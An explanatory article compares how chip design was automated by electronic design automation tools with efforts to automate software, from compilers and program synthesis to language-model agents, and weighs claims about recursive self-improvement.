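# Can software improve itself as hardware design was automated?

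## The comparison between hardware and software

Computer hardware is the physical machine, especially the chips that do the calculating. Software is the set of instructions that the machine carries out. Since the 1980s, engineers have used computer programs for much of the detailed work of chip design, while people went on writing most software by hand. That began to change in the 2020s, when AI systems became able to write working programs. It is now a practical question whether software development can be automated as chip design was, and whether programs can then improve the programs that write them.

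Forecasters care about this because human engineers limit technical progress. They are scarce, they take decades to raise and train, and nobody can speed up their thinking. If machines did the designing, the supply of designers would grow with the supply of machines, and each generation might produce the next one sooner. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

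Sixty years later, *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says an AI system that designs and develops its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. Anthropic adds that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable. Scientific American's account was less guarded, reporting that the company claimed AI systems may be on the cusp of doing this.

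### Lanier's complaint and Kurzweil's reply

Comparisons of hardware with software usually start with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) focused on the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Adding components to a simple chip makes each of them cheaper, but a crowded chip is more likely to be faulty, so past some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. Moore estimated that this number had roughly doubled every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast, he based it on five data points. In 1975 he slowed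 the rate to a doubling every two years, and the industry came to treat the forecast as a target. Moore's law is therefore a pattern that many people worked hard to sustain, and nothing in physics guarantees it.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought his colleagues drew far too much from this curve. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) granted that hardware was improving exponentially, with speed for a given cost doubling every year and a half or so, but he called software the "Great Shame" of the field. He described a reverse Moore's law, in which programs grew until they used up whatever speed and memory new machines offered. Programs were also brittle, because a small fault could stop one altogether, while a physical structure would only bend. Old code was hard to discard because new software had to work with it.

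Lanier's example for lay readers was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching by content. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later, on a laptop that was faster in every respect, he had to let it run overnight. At the rate of doubling Lanier gives, processors become about a hundred times faster in ten years. If "overnight" means eight hours, the new laptop could have done about 800 times as much calculation as the old one did.

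Lanier gave several reasons for this. Bigger disks hold more files, and for many tasks twice the data means much more than twice the work. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections through which processors read the disks, so the processor presumably spent much of the night waiting for data. Old code had accumulated, and hurried programmers took shortcuts that made later programmers' work harder. Lanier suspected that some of these failings might arise even if "non-human agents" were writing the code. He did not know whether software was unwieldy because people are careless or because of something in the nature of software, and he thought that forecasts of runaway machine intelligence depended on the answer.

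Researchers were already trying to make software write itself by 2000. In evolutionary programming, a computer makes many variants of a program, keeps the ones that score best on a test, and repeats the process with those. Lanier took part in such research and enjoyed it, but he wrote that more than a decade of work around the world had produced impressive isolated results and nothing that improved software in general. He also doubted that one quickly changing part of a system could transform the rest, because in every case he knew of, the parts that change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to a new drug but would need a very long time to become owls. Before machines could design their successors, somebody would have to write the software that starts the process, and Lanier saw no evidence that humans could. In the essay, which the website Edge published, he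 predicted that computers would not become "virtuoso engineers" in the next half century if the previous half century of software was any guide.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster whom Lanier had criticised by name, replied the following summer in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001), using speech recognition as his example. In 1985, a $5,000 package had a 1,000-word vocabulary and fairly poor accuracy, needed three hours of training, and could not handle continuous speech. In 2001, a $50 package had a 100,000-word vocabulary, handled continuous speech, was far more accurate, and needed only five minutes of training. Kurzweil blamed slow computers on users who kept asking for more functions, and said the delays would soon disappear for anyone willing to stop adding them. He invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old machine. He also denied that complex software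 had to be brittle, since programs were already landing aircraft and he knew of no crash they had caused.

After forty years in the field, Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors (the amount of calculation that a dollar buys) doubled about every year. He based the software estimate on his own teams, in which three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen or more would have needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. That is a fall from at least 144 person-months to about 12, which is roughly consistent with the 18-fold gain that doubling every six years would produce over the same period. Both claims still rest on one man's recollection. His figures also support a good part of Lanier's case, because they imply that hardware becomes 64 times better in the six years it takes programmers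 to become twice as productive.

Lanier and Kurzweil measured different things, and neither isolated the quality of the code. Lanier looked at how long a whole computer takes to do a job, and how often it fails, as the user's files and demands grow. Kurzweil looked at what a given sum of money buys in one product from his own field, pattern recognition. His comparison counts some hardware progress as software progress, because the 2001 package ran on a far faster computer than the 1985 one. Lanier's comparison has roughly the opposite fault, because it counts the growth of the job against the program. He admitted that he was not being entirely fair, and that speech recognition had improved.

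Kurzweil's forecast has held up better than Lanier's, though not for the reason he stressed. His main plan for machine intelligence was to reverse-engineer the brain, region by region. He mentioned neural nets, which adjust themselves to data instead of following hand-written rules, as one of several ways to make systems more complex without making them brittle. Neural nets now write programs, but their developers did not build them by copying the brain in detail. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Lanier's prediction, though one can argue over the word "virtuoso". Lanier's complaints about bloat and old code could still hold, whether people or machines write the code.

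### How fast a product improves, and who designs it

The contrast between hardware and software mixes the question of how fast a product improves with the question of who designs it. Moore's law bears only on the first, since the number of components on a chip could double at the same rate whether engineers designed it by hand or a program did.

Moore's article supports this. It mentions design automation once, as something that might "perhaps" one day turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without special engineering. The doubling was already under way when he wrote it. Most of the factors he cited in 1975 to explain the growth were manufacturing improvements. According to the Computer History Museum, he attributed it to advances in photolithography (the printing of circuit patterns with light), wafer size and process technology, along with clever circuits and devices.

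Chip progress came to need many more people, even as design was automated. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's law therefore depended on a fast-growing human workforce, which is close to the opposite of a process that runs itself. This does not show that design automation failed, because the increase might have been even larger without it.

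The reverse combination is just as possible. Machines could write nearly all software without software improving any faster than before, if deciding what to build turned out to be the hard part. Chip design is a precedent for the second question, the division of labour. Engineers describe what a circuit should do, and programs work out much of the detail and check it. Those programs run on chips that earlier programs helped to design, and people disagree about whether this already makes chip-making recursive.

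### Terms

Programmers write *source code*, which is human-readable text in a programming language. A processor cannot run this text directly, so a program called a *compiler* translates it into instructions that the processor can run.

A *specification* states what a program or circuit must do, not how it does it. For a program that sorts a guest list, the specification might be that the output contains the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. *Verification* means checking that the program or circuit meets its specification, by testing, simulation or mathematical proof. Tests on a few hundred guest lists can miss errors that occur only on other lists. A proof can cover every possible list, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the specification. If the specification required only alphabetical order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list has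 no names out of order.

A *language model* is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text, including source code, to predict what comes next. It generates text by repeating this prediction, and can write a program in response to a request in plain English. A *coding agent* is a language model running in a loop, where it reads files, edits code, runs tests and revises its work when they fail. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and tests. The distinction between model and scaffold matters for self-improvement because an agent can edit a scaffold like any other source code, whereas getting a new model usually requires another round of training.

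### Four claims

When people say that software is starting to build itself, they may mean any of four things:

1. Machines help people write software. A programmer asks a chatbot for a few lines that read dates out of a spreadsheet, pastes them into her own program and corrects what is wrong. Anthropic describes its staff working this way between 2023 and 2025.
2. Machines write software. A customer reports that an export button does nothing. A coding agent finds the fault, changes the code and runs the tests, and a person approves the result.
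3. Machines improve the software that does the writing. A coding agent is slow to find the right file in large projects, so its developers have it rewrite the search tool in its own scaffold, and the next version works faster.
4. Such improvement sustains itself. Here the example has to be imaginary: the faster agent finds a second improvement that makes a third easier to find, and this goes on for many rounds with no extra staff or computers.

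Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A company in which machines write nearly all the code has established the second claim but may have no case for the fourth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on risks to civilisation, similarly argues that a growing share of AI participation in research does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, and that a change to one component need not make the whole system better at research. The faster search tool, for example, saves a few minutes on every task but does not help the agent think of the next thing worth fixing. According to the paper, improvement does not require a lone program rewriting itself and could equally come from a loop of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing hardware, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

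The step from the third claim to the fourth is the easiest to miss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the fourth "self-sustaining acceleration" and defines it as the case in which AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. It notes that some writers treat the full automation of AI research as sufficient for this, but it distinguishes the two. Even with no human involved, progress can slow down if improvements become harder to find quickly enough. Suppose each round of improvement makes an agent 10% faster. If each new improvement takes 20% more work to find than the last, each round lasts about 9% longer than the one before, and progress slows down. If it takes only 5% more work, each round is about 4.5% shorter, and progress speeds up.

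## How chip design was automated and what engineers still do

Engineers describe a circuit and programs work out its layout, a division of labour that has changed little in more than thirty years. Engineers call these programs electronic design automation tools and the sequence of steps the design flow.

### From a description to a layout file

A digital chip is made of transistors, which are very small switches. Groups of transistors form *gates*, which take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. Other groups form *registers*, which hold a value until the next tick of the chip's clock. In almost everything a processor does, values leave some registers, pass through gates, and reach other registers before the next tick.

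Chip design starts with architecture. Engineers decide what the chip is for, how many processor cores and how much memory it gets, and how much speed they will give up to save power. Programs can simulate the options and estimate how each would perform, but engineers choose among them.

Engineers then describe the design at *register-transfer level* (RTL), in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. RTL code lists the registers and states what happens to their values between one tick and the next. It looks much like an ordinary program, except that all the parts it describes operate at once, while the instructions of a program mostly run one after another. In Verilog, a choice between two signals takes one line:

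`assign y = s ? a : b;`

If s is 1, y equals a, and otherwise y equals b. The engineer has specified what the circuit does but hasn't chosen the gates or where to place them.

*Logic synthesis* supplies the gates. The synthesis program first turns the line into a logical formula, (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b). Built literally, with two AND gates, an OR gate and an inverter for the NOT, this takes 20 transistors in the standard technology. A NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1, needs fewer transistors than an AND or an OR gate, and four NAND gates can do the whole job:

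1. s NAND s gives NOT s.
2. s NAND a gives 0 only when s and a are both 1.
3. (NOT s) NAND b gives 0 only when s is 0 and b is 1.
4. Feeding the results of steps 2 and 3 into a last NAND gate gives y.

This version takes 16 transistors, or 14 if an inverter replaces the first gate. The program searches for such savings across the whole design. It builds the design from a *cell library*, a catalogue of ready-made gates and registers whose size, speed and power use are known. The engineer picks the library and sets goals such as the clock speed, and the program picks the cells. It then outputs a *netlist*, a list of the cells and the connections between them.

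A netlist contains no positions, so a placement program has to choose one for every cell. Even 20 cells can be arranged in 20 slots in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways (20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1). A computer that checked a billion arrangements per second would need about 77 years to try them all, and real designs have thousands or millions of cells. Placement programs therefore use heuristics, which are methods that find good answers without guaranteeing the best one. In simulated annealing, an old example, the program starts from an arbitrary arrangement and keeps swapping cells. It accepts swaps that shorten the wires and, early on, some that lengthen them, to avoid getting stuck in the first mediocre arrangement it finds. Engineers usually still plan the rough layout, including the outline of the chip and the positions of large blocks such as memories.

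A routing program then draws the wires in several layers of metal, so that no two wires touch where they shouldn't. Engineers decide how many layers to pay for and how power reaches the cells. If too many wires have to pass through the same area, the engineers may have to move the large blocks and run the program again.

Timing analysis shows whether signals arrive in time. At a clock speed of 1 GHz, a signal has 1,000 picoseconds to get from one register to the next. If it passes through 14 gates that take 60 picoseconds each, and the wires add another 200, it takes 1,040 picoseconds and arrives 40 too late. The program can find this path by adding up the delays and can often fix it with faster cells or shorter wires. When it can't, an engineer might go back to the RTL and spread the calculation over two ticks. Results then arrive a tick later, and other parts of the chip may have to change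 too.

Verification goes on throughout the design process. Programs can automatically check that the gates match the RTL. For the choice between a and b, an *equivalence checker* could try all eight combinations of s, a and b. A circuit with 64 inputs has more than 10^19 combinations, so for larger circuits the checker relies on mathematical proof. Checking that the RTL does what the customer wants takes much more human work. Engineers write a *testbench*, code that feeds inputs to the simulated design and compares the outputs with the right answers. Often they also write a *reference model*, a separate and simpler description of correct behaviour. They have to decide what to test, what counts as right, and when they have tested enough.

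The flow ends with a layout file, usually in GDSII format, that lists the shapes to print in each layer. Programs check those shapes against the factory's rules on width and spacing, and check that the drawn circuit matches the netlist. Engineers then decide whether to *tape out*, which means sending the file to the factory.

### How the tools took over

Until the mid-1970s, engineers did most of this by hand. They drew logic diagrams, chose a place for each gate and drew the wires. The first computer systems for chip layout did little more than record these drawings. In the early 1970s, researchers began writing placement and routing programs, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, produced SPICE, a simulator that calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit before anyone builds it.

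Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980) taught a simplified way to design chips, with layout rules that did not depend on the details of one factory. Students could design a working chip without knowing much about manufacturing. A service called MOSIS made their chips affordable to manufacture by putting many small projects on the same wafer. Other researchers worked on *silicon compilers*, programs meant to turn a description of a chip into its layout. The industry ended up with separate tools for synthesis, placement and routing, and later had to recombine them because a decision in one step affects the others.

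Verilog appeared in the mid-1980s, and engineers first used it to describe circuits for simulation. Within a few years, commercial synthesis tools could turn these descriptions into gates. The tools could start from precise, machine-readable text that engineers were already writing for simulation.

The chip industry estimated the savings from better design technology in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint forecast of what chip-making would need. ITRS's *Design* (2001) put the cost of designing a chip for a handheld organiser at about $15 million, and at $342 million if design technology had not improved since 1993. ITRS's *Design* (2011) put the cost of the hardware design of a chip for a portable consumer device at $25.7 million, and at roughly $7.7 billion without the improvements made between 1993 and 2009. The estimated benefit grew from a factor of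 about 23 to 300.

I wouldn't treat these factors as savings.

Companies would have made a simpler chip, or none, rather than pay $7.7 billion to design one for a portable device. The ITRS roadmap also counts reusable blocks and better working methods as design technology, so not all of the estimated gain came from automation. But even if the true factor were a tenth of the estimate, one engineer would be doing work that once needed thirty. Even so, in 2011 the roadmap called the cost of design the greatest threat to the industry's progress, because the number of transistors on a chip was growing faster than engineers' ability to make good use of them. The software the chip required raised the total cost from $25.7 million to $39.8 million.

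### Why these steps could be automated

Synthesis, placement and routing all start from a formal input. A line of Verilog has one agreed meaning, so the software can process it without having to infer what the engineer meant. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a plan for fully automated processor design from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, points out that this is also a limit. Customers state what they want in vague natural language, and experts have to translate it into the precise descriptions that conventional tools require.

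There are astronomically many ways to arrange a netlist, but they all use the same small catalogue of parts, which also narrows the search. A program can score any arrangement by area, power and delay. These goals conflict, since a faster gate is usually bigger, but each has a unit, unlike the goal of making a settings page less confusing. An equivalence checker can confirm that a rewritten circuit still does the same thing, so a synthesis program can try aggressive rewrites without anybody having to read the result.

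Chip companies also had good financial reason to pay for tools that prevent mistakes. A software company can often fix a bug by sending out an update, but a bug in a finished chip may require a *re-spin*, in which the company corrects the design and has the factory make the chip again. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

Costly errors alone do not make circuit design automatable. Analog circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as those from a radio antenna, and engineers still design most of them by hand, even though an error can force a re-spin there too. The parts interact more strongly than in digital circuits, designers have to balance more properties at once, and the circuit does not divide neatly into standard cells. This difference suggests that digital design could be automated mainly because it had formal input and standard parts.

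### Verification still takes the time

Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, has long tracked chip projects through surveys by Wilson Research Group. Foster (2020), in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, reported that the average number of design engineers on a project had grown by about 3% a year since 2007, and the number of verification engineers by 6.8%. Over 13 years, the number of designers grew by about half, while the number of verification engineers more than doubled. By 2022, according to Siemens EDA's *Part 8*, a typical project had about as many verification engineers as designers, and processor projects could have five verification engineers for each designer. Designers spent 49% of their time on verification. If the verification engineers did nothing else, about three quarters of the engineering work on a typical project went into verification.

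Even so, most new chips do not work the first time. Foster put first-silicon success, the share of projects that need no re-spin before production, at about 32% in 2020. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives Siemens's figures from the next two surveys, 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which announced the latest survey in September, reports 5%.

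The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the drop from 24% to 14% may partly reflect different people answering. This change doesn't affect the falls from 2020 to 2022 and from 2024 to 2026. But according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 320 of the 604 participants in 2026 worked on this type of chip, so 5% is about 16 people. Makers of processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually hard to verify, were also strongly represented.

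Frank Schirrmeister of the tool vendor Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four re-spins. Siemens does not attribute the failures to one cause, but it suggests that more of them now come from interactions between hardware, software, power and security, which can go wrong even when each block passes its own tests. That is plausible, but Siemens sells verification tools and so benefits from this explanation.

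Verification is hard to automate partly because somebody has to know what the chip is supposed to do. Foster found that design errors were the leading cause of functional flaws in 2020, and that engineers often complained of specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. An equivalence checker can't catch errors in the RTL that result, because it only checks that the gates match the RTL. Engineers have begun to use AI tools for some verification work. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants use AI beyond pilot projects, mainly for debugging and writing tests, but only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. The survey's definition of AI also includes older machine learning and optimisation methods.

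### Google's dispute over learned placement

The best-known attempt to improve the automated steps with machine learning concerns placement. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a neural network that places *macros*, the large blocks that engineers often still placed by hand. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores. The network placed one macro at a time, a conventional method placed the small cells around them, and the finished layout was scored on estimated wire length and crowding. Practice on earlier chip blocks was supposed to make the network better at placing new ones. The team claimed that the network could produce a layout in under six hours that matched or beat human experts' work on power, speed and area, and that Google had used it in designing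 its own AI chips.

Other researchers had trouble confirming this. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed parts of the method that Google had not released. They reported in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, the decades-old swapping method, generally did as well as Google's method or better on their test circuits. Igor Markov of Synopsys argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the Nature paper left out information needed to reproduce it, and that the method was slower than existing ones and gave worse results.

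Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean responded in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They said the San Diego team had not first trained the network on earlier chips, had used much less computing power, had stopped training too soon, and had tested it on circuits unlike modern chips. They added that Google had kept using the method, by then called AlphaChip, and that other chipmakers had built on it.

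The complaint about skipped training is serious because learning from earlier chips was the main advantage the Google team claimed over older methods. The most useful comparison would test AlphaChip against the best commercial tools on Google's own designs, with equal computing time, but outsiders can't run it because those designs are secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit to manufacture, but weaker evidence that an older method would have done worse.

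AlphaChip only concerns the part of the design flow that was already mostly automatic. Even if every claim in the Nature paper is right, engineers still have to write the RTL.

### Language models that write RTL

Since RTL is text, language models can write it and use the design tools to find errors in it. The most ambitious result so far comes from Verkor, a company that develops an agent for chip design. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that the agent went from a 219-word requirements document to the layout of a complete processor in 12 hours, without human help. The document specified a simple processor using RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, with a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. The agent's design reached 1.48 GHz. The paper compares its performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011.

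The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the Verilog, and tested each module separately. It then ran test programs on the simulated processor and compared the results step by step with those of Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator. In one test, a register contained the wrong value. The agent searched the simulation record and found that the processor had jumped to a new place in the program but had still executed an instruction it should have discarded. Once the test programs passed, the agent used open-source tools to lay out the chip, read the timing reports, and rewrote the Verilog where signals were too slow.

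This is impressive, but the evidence is the company's own report, and the company does not report fabricating a chip. The layout uses ASAP7, a model of a manufacturing process that universities use for research and that no factory offers. Commercial processors also get far more checking than a comparison with Spike on a set of test programs. The agent had an unusually good reference model because RISC-V is a public standard with a ready-made simulator. A company designing something new would have to write its own reference model first.

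Krishna and colleagues report that the agent sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran in order, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. Timing reports led it to correct such mistakes, but this took extra work. The results also depended heavily on how the requirements were worded. When the document did not limit the average number of clock ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much worse processor. For these reasons, they think experienced architects will remain essential. They also predict that teams with such agents could finish the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, but they have not shown this.

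Other work is more modest. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), Mohammed built two simple processors with an agent that engineers guided, especially during debugging and synthesis. He loaded one onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, and took the other as far as synthesis. Zhang and colleagues want QiMeng to eventually improve itself by learning from the designs it produces, but in 2025 they were still in the first of three planned phases. *LACE* (2026), a paper on using agents to add instructions to RISC-V processors, concluded that none of the language-model methods it reviewed could yet generate whole processors with high success rates. Verkor's result doesn't refute that, because one successful project doesn't show how often the method works.

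Some chips designed with the help of language models have been sent for fabrication. Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Silicon*, describe a contest in which students prompted language models to write Verilog and checked it with standard tools. Of the 604 participants in 2026, 68.7% had never used Verilog. Two winning student designs passed the final layout checks and were sent for fabrication, along with nine others that mentors and professional engineers had finished. Only 22 of the 108 teams completed all the stages, which suggests that producing a first draft of the RTL was not the hardest part. Mirfasihi and colleagues stress that no language model designed a correct chip on its own. They also had no comparison group working without language models, so the models' contribution can't be separated from that of the mentors and templates. As an example of a chip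 that was fabricated, they cite Chip-Chat, a 2023 project in which researchers developed the design in conversation with a language model.

Agents may design better circuits if they don't start with RTL. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents first describe a circuit in a higher-level form, used a program to translate that into RTL, and then had the agents refine the RTL. Across 11 tasks, the resulting designs ran 2.6 times as fast on average as those the agents wrote directly in RTL. The researchers tested the designs on FPGAs, so the gain could differ on custom chips. Human engineers have long used this kind of translation, called high-level synthesis. It seems to help agents in much the same way, by handling details they would otherwise have to get right themselves.

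Researchers have paid less attention to checking designs than to writing them. *ChipBench* (2026), a set of test problems for language models, criticises earlier sets for testing only whether models can write Verilog and ignoring the reference models used to check it, which take the industry more effort to produce. An agent that writes both a design and its reference model could make the same mistake in both, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

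### The part that people still write

When engineers design a digital chip today, most of what they type is code. They write the RTL in Verilog or VHDL, the testbenches and reference models in similar or ordinary programming languages, and scripts that set targets for the tools. This makes chip design a less encouraging precedent for automated software than it first seems. Synthesis does for Verilog roughly what a compiler does for a language such as C, and programmers have had compilers since the 1950s. Hardware design caught up with software in this respect, but people still had to write the code in both fields.

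The same overlap lets progress in one field carry over to the other. Verkor's agent runs on general-purpose language models, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that its mistakes in Verilog come from the large amount of ordinary software in the models' training data. If language models can reliably turn a loose request into correct code, they will remove much of the remaining manual work in both chip design and software. Chip designers would still have to verify that the code does what the customer meant, which already takes them longer than writing it.

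## Programs generated from a specification

Programmers began automating their work about thirty years before chip designers had commercial logic synthesis. Until 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine instructions or assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. They called anything that made this easier "automatic programming". Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that to many people the phrase meant little more than writing names instead of numeric codes and memory addresses.

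### What compilers automated

John Backus led the IBM team that wrote the first compiler for Fortran, a language in which scientists could write formulas much as they would on paper. Most programmers doubted that a machine could write efficient programs. The systems they had tried made computers five to ten times slower, and some promoters had claimed that awkward clerical tools had almost human understanding. Computer time was expensive, so the team expected to be in serious trouble if Fortran programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

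Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, describe an early job in which a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions, or about 21 per statement, in six minutes. The first run gave a wrong answer because of an error in one of his statements, which he found and fixed. He estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days, or six times as long if he worked eight hours a day, plus an unknown time for debugging. Backus and colleagues warn that one job is seldom a good measure of a system, especially when its developers choose the job. But a year and a half into Fortran's use, Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, estimated that it reduced programming and debugging costs by about four to one. He also thought that Fortran was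 producing over half of the instructions written for some sixty installations of the IBM 704, the computer it was made for.

The compiler did more than look up each symbol in a table. Given the formula for the root of a quadratic equation, it worked out the order of the operations, calculated B/2 only once although it appeared twice, and squared B/2 by multiplying instead of calling a slower routine for powers. It first produced a program for an imaginary machine with many index registers, which a program uses to step through lists. A later stage fitted that program to the 704's three index registers.

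Compilers, like logic synthesis tools, left people to decide what to build. A Fortran programmer who wanted a sorted list still had to choose a sorting method and write its loops. In both hardware and software, tools automated the translation of text that people write into lower-level forms. Automation removed more of the total labour in hardware, largely because a chip has more layers beneath that text, down to the shapes of its wires.

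### Brooks's argument

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the best-known reason to think automation would stop at this level. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divided the work of making software into essential and accidental tasks. The essential work is figuring out what information the program handles, what should happen to it, and how the parts affect each other. The accidental work is expressing this design in a programming language and fitting it to a machine. Brooks thought most of the big gains so far had come from reducing the accidental part. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

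If a share *a* of the work is accidental and a tool eliminates it, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths. If half the work is accidental, even a perfect tool only doubles productivity.

Fortran fits this account, because its four-to-one saving means that at least three quarters of the cost of programming and debugging in the 1950s was accidental, and each later tool had less accidental cost left to remove. Kurzweil estimated that productivity in software development doubled about every six years, which is only a little over threefold per decade, even with all tools combined.

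The argument has two weak points. Nobody has measured how much of the work is essential, and people can easily call a task accidental just because a machine can now do it. The arithmetic also depends on tools not reducing the essential work. Compilers didn't reduce it, but a program that could work out what its users need would. A fairer test is to give a machine an exact statement of the goal, see how much of the remaining work it can do, and then see whether it can write the statement itself.

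Researchers have tried for decades to generate programs from specifications. Brooks accepted that machines could do this in a few fields, such as sorting, where a handful of parameters describe the problem and experts know which method suits each case. He saw little reason to expect it to work for ordinary software.

### Program synthesis

*Program synthesis* is the automatic search for a program that satisfies a specification. The specification might be a logical formula, an existing program or a set of examples, and each calls for a different kind of search.

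Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger, in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980), treated the search for a program as theorem proving. For a program that divides whole numbers, the specification is the theorem that for any whole numbers i ≥ 0 and j > 0, there are whole numbers q and r such that i = qj + r and 0 ≤ r < j. The prover must find a proof that constructs q and r. If i < j, then q = 0 and r = i satisfy the theorem. Otherwise, the prover assumes that the theorem holds for the smaller number i − j, which gives it q′ and r′. It then takes q = q′ + 1 and r = r′.

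This proof is already a program. The two cases become an if-statement, and the assumption about smaller numbers becomes the program's call to itself. For 17 and 5, the program subtracts 5 three times and has 2 left, so q is 3 and r is 2. The program needs no separate check because it comes with a proof. Finding the proof is the difficult part. For anything much longer than a textbook exercise, a person usually had to guide the prover or give it facts about the subject.

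Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues replaced most of the deduction with search in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006). In their system, Sketch, the programmer writes a specification and a partial program with holes for the computer to fill. One part of the system proposes values that work on a short list of test inputs, and a checker looks for an input on which they fail. If the checker finds one, the system adds this *counterexample* to the list and repeats the process.

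Suppose the specification is 10x, and the programmer wants to avoid multiplying because shifts are faster on many processors. Shifting a binary number left by one place doubles it, so shifting it left by n places multiplies it by 2^n. The sketch is (x shifted left by a) + (x shifted left by b), where a and b are the holes.

1. The first test input is x = 0. Every choice of a and b gives 0, which is correct, so the search proposes a = b = 0. The candidate program is x + x.
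2. The checker compares x + x with 10x and returns x = 1, where the candidate gives 2 instead of 10.
3. The search now needs 2^a + 2^b = 10. Since 8 + 2 = 10, it proposes a = 3 and b = 1.
4. The checker looks for an x where 8x + 2x differs from 10x. There is none, so the program is correct for every x.

A 32-bit x can take more than four billion values, but the search needed only two of them. To check the others without trying each one, the checker turns the question "is there an x for which these differ?" into a logical formula and passes it to a *solver*, a program that either finds such an x or proves that there is none. Solar-Lezama and colleagues used the method on the AES encryption standard, where it filled in the most complex part of an efficient implementation in about an hour. The programmer still had to write the sketch, and so had to know roughly what the answer looked like.

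Most people can't write a formula or a sketch, but they can give an example. Sumit Gulwani's *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011) led to Flash Fill, which Microsoft shipped in Excel 2013. A user with a column of full names types "Lee" next to "Ann Lee", and Excel offers to fill in the other surnames. Many programs fit this one example, including "take the last word", "take the last three letters", "take everything after the first space" and "always write Lee". Flash Fill stores all the matching programs in a compact form and ranks them, preferring simple and general ones. If the user then types "Smith" next to "Mary Jane Smith", "take the last word" is the only one of the four that still fits.

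Flash Fill probably reached more people than any other form of program synthesis at the time. It relies on a small language designed for splitting and joining text, and on a user who can see at a glance whether the results are right.

### Searching for shorter and faster programs

A *superoptimiser* searches for the shortest or fastest program that does the same job as an existing one. The existing program serves as a complete specification, so nobody has to write a separate specification.

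Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, and eliminated nearly all the wrong ones by running each on a few test inputs. The best-known program it found computes the sign of a number, giving 1, 0 or −1, in four instructions on a Motorola 68020 processor. The program gets the answer from the way the processor records carries in addition and subtraction, instead of comparing the number with zero and jumping to one of three places, as a programmer normally would. The search could reach programs of about 12 instructions, and only when it was limited to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction.

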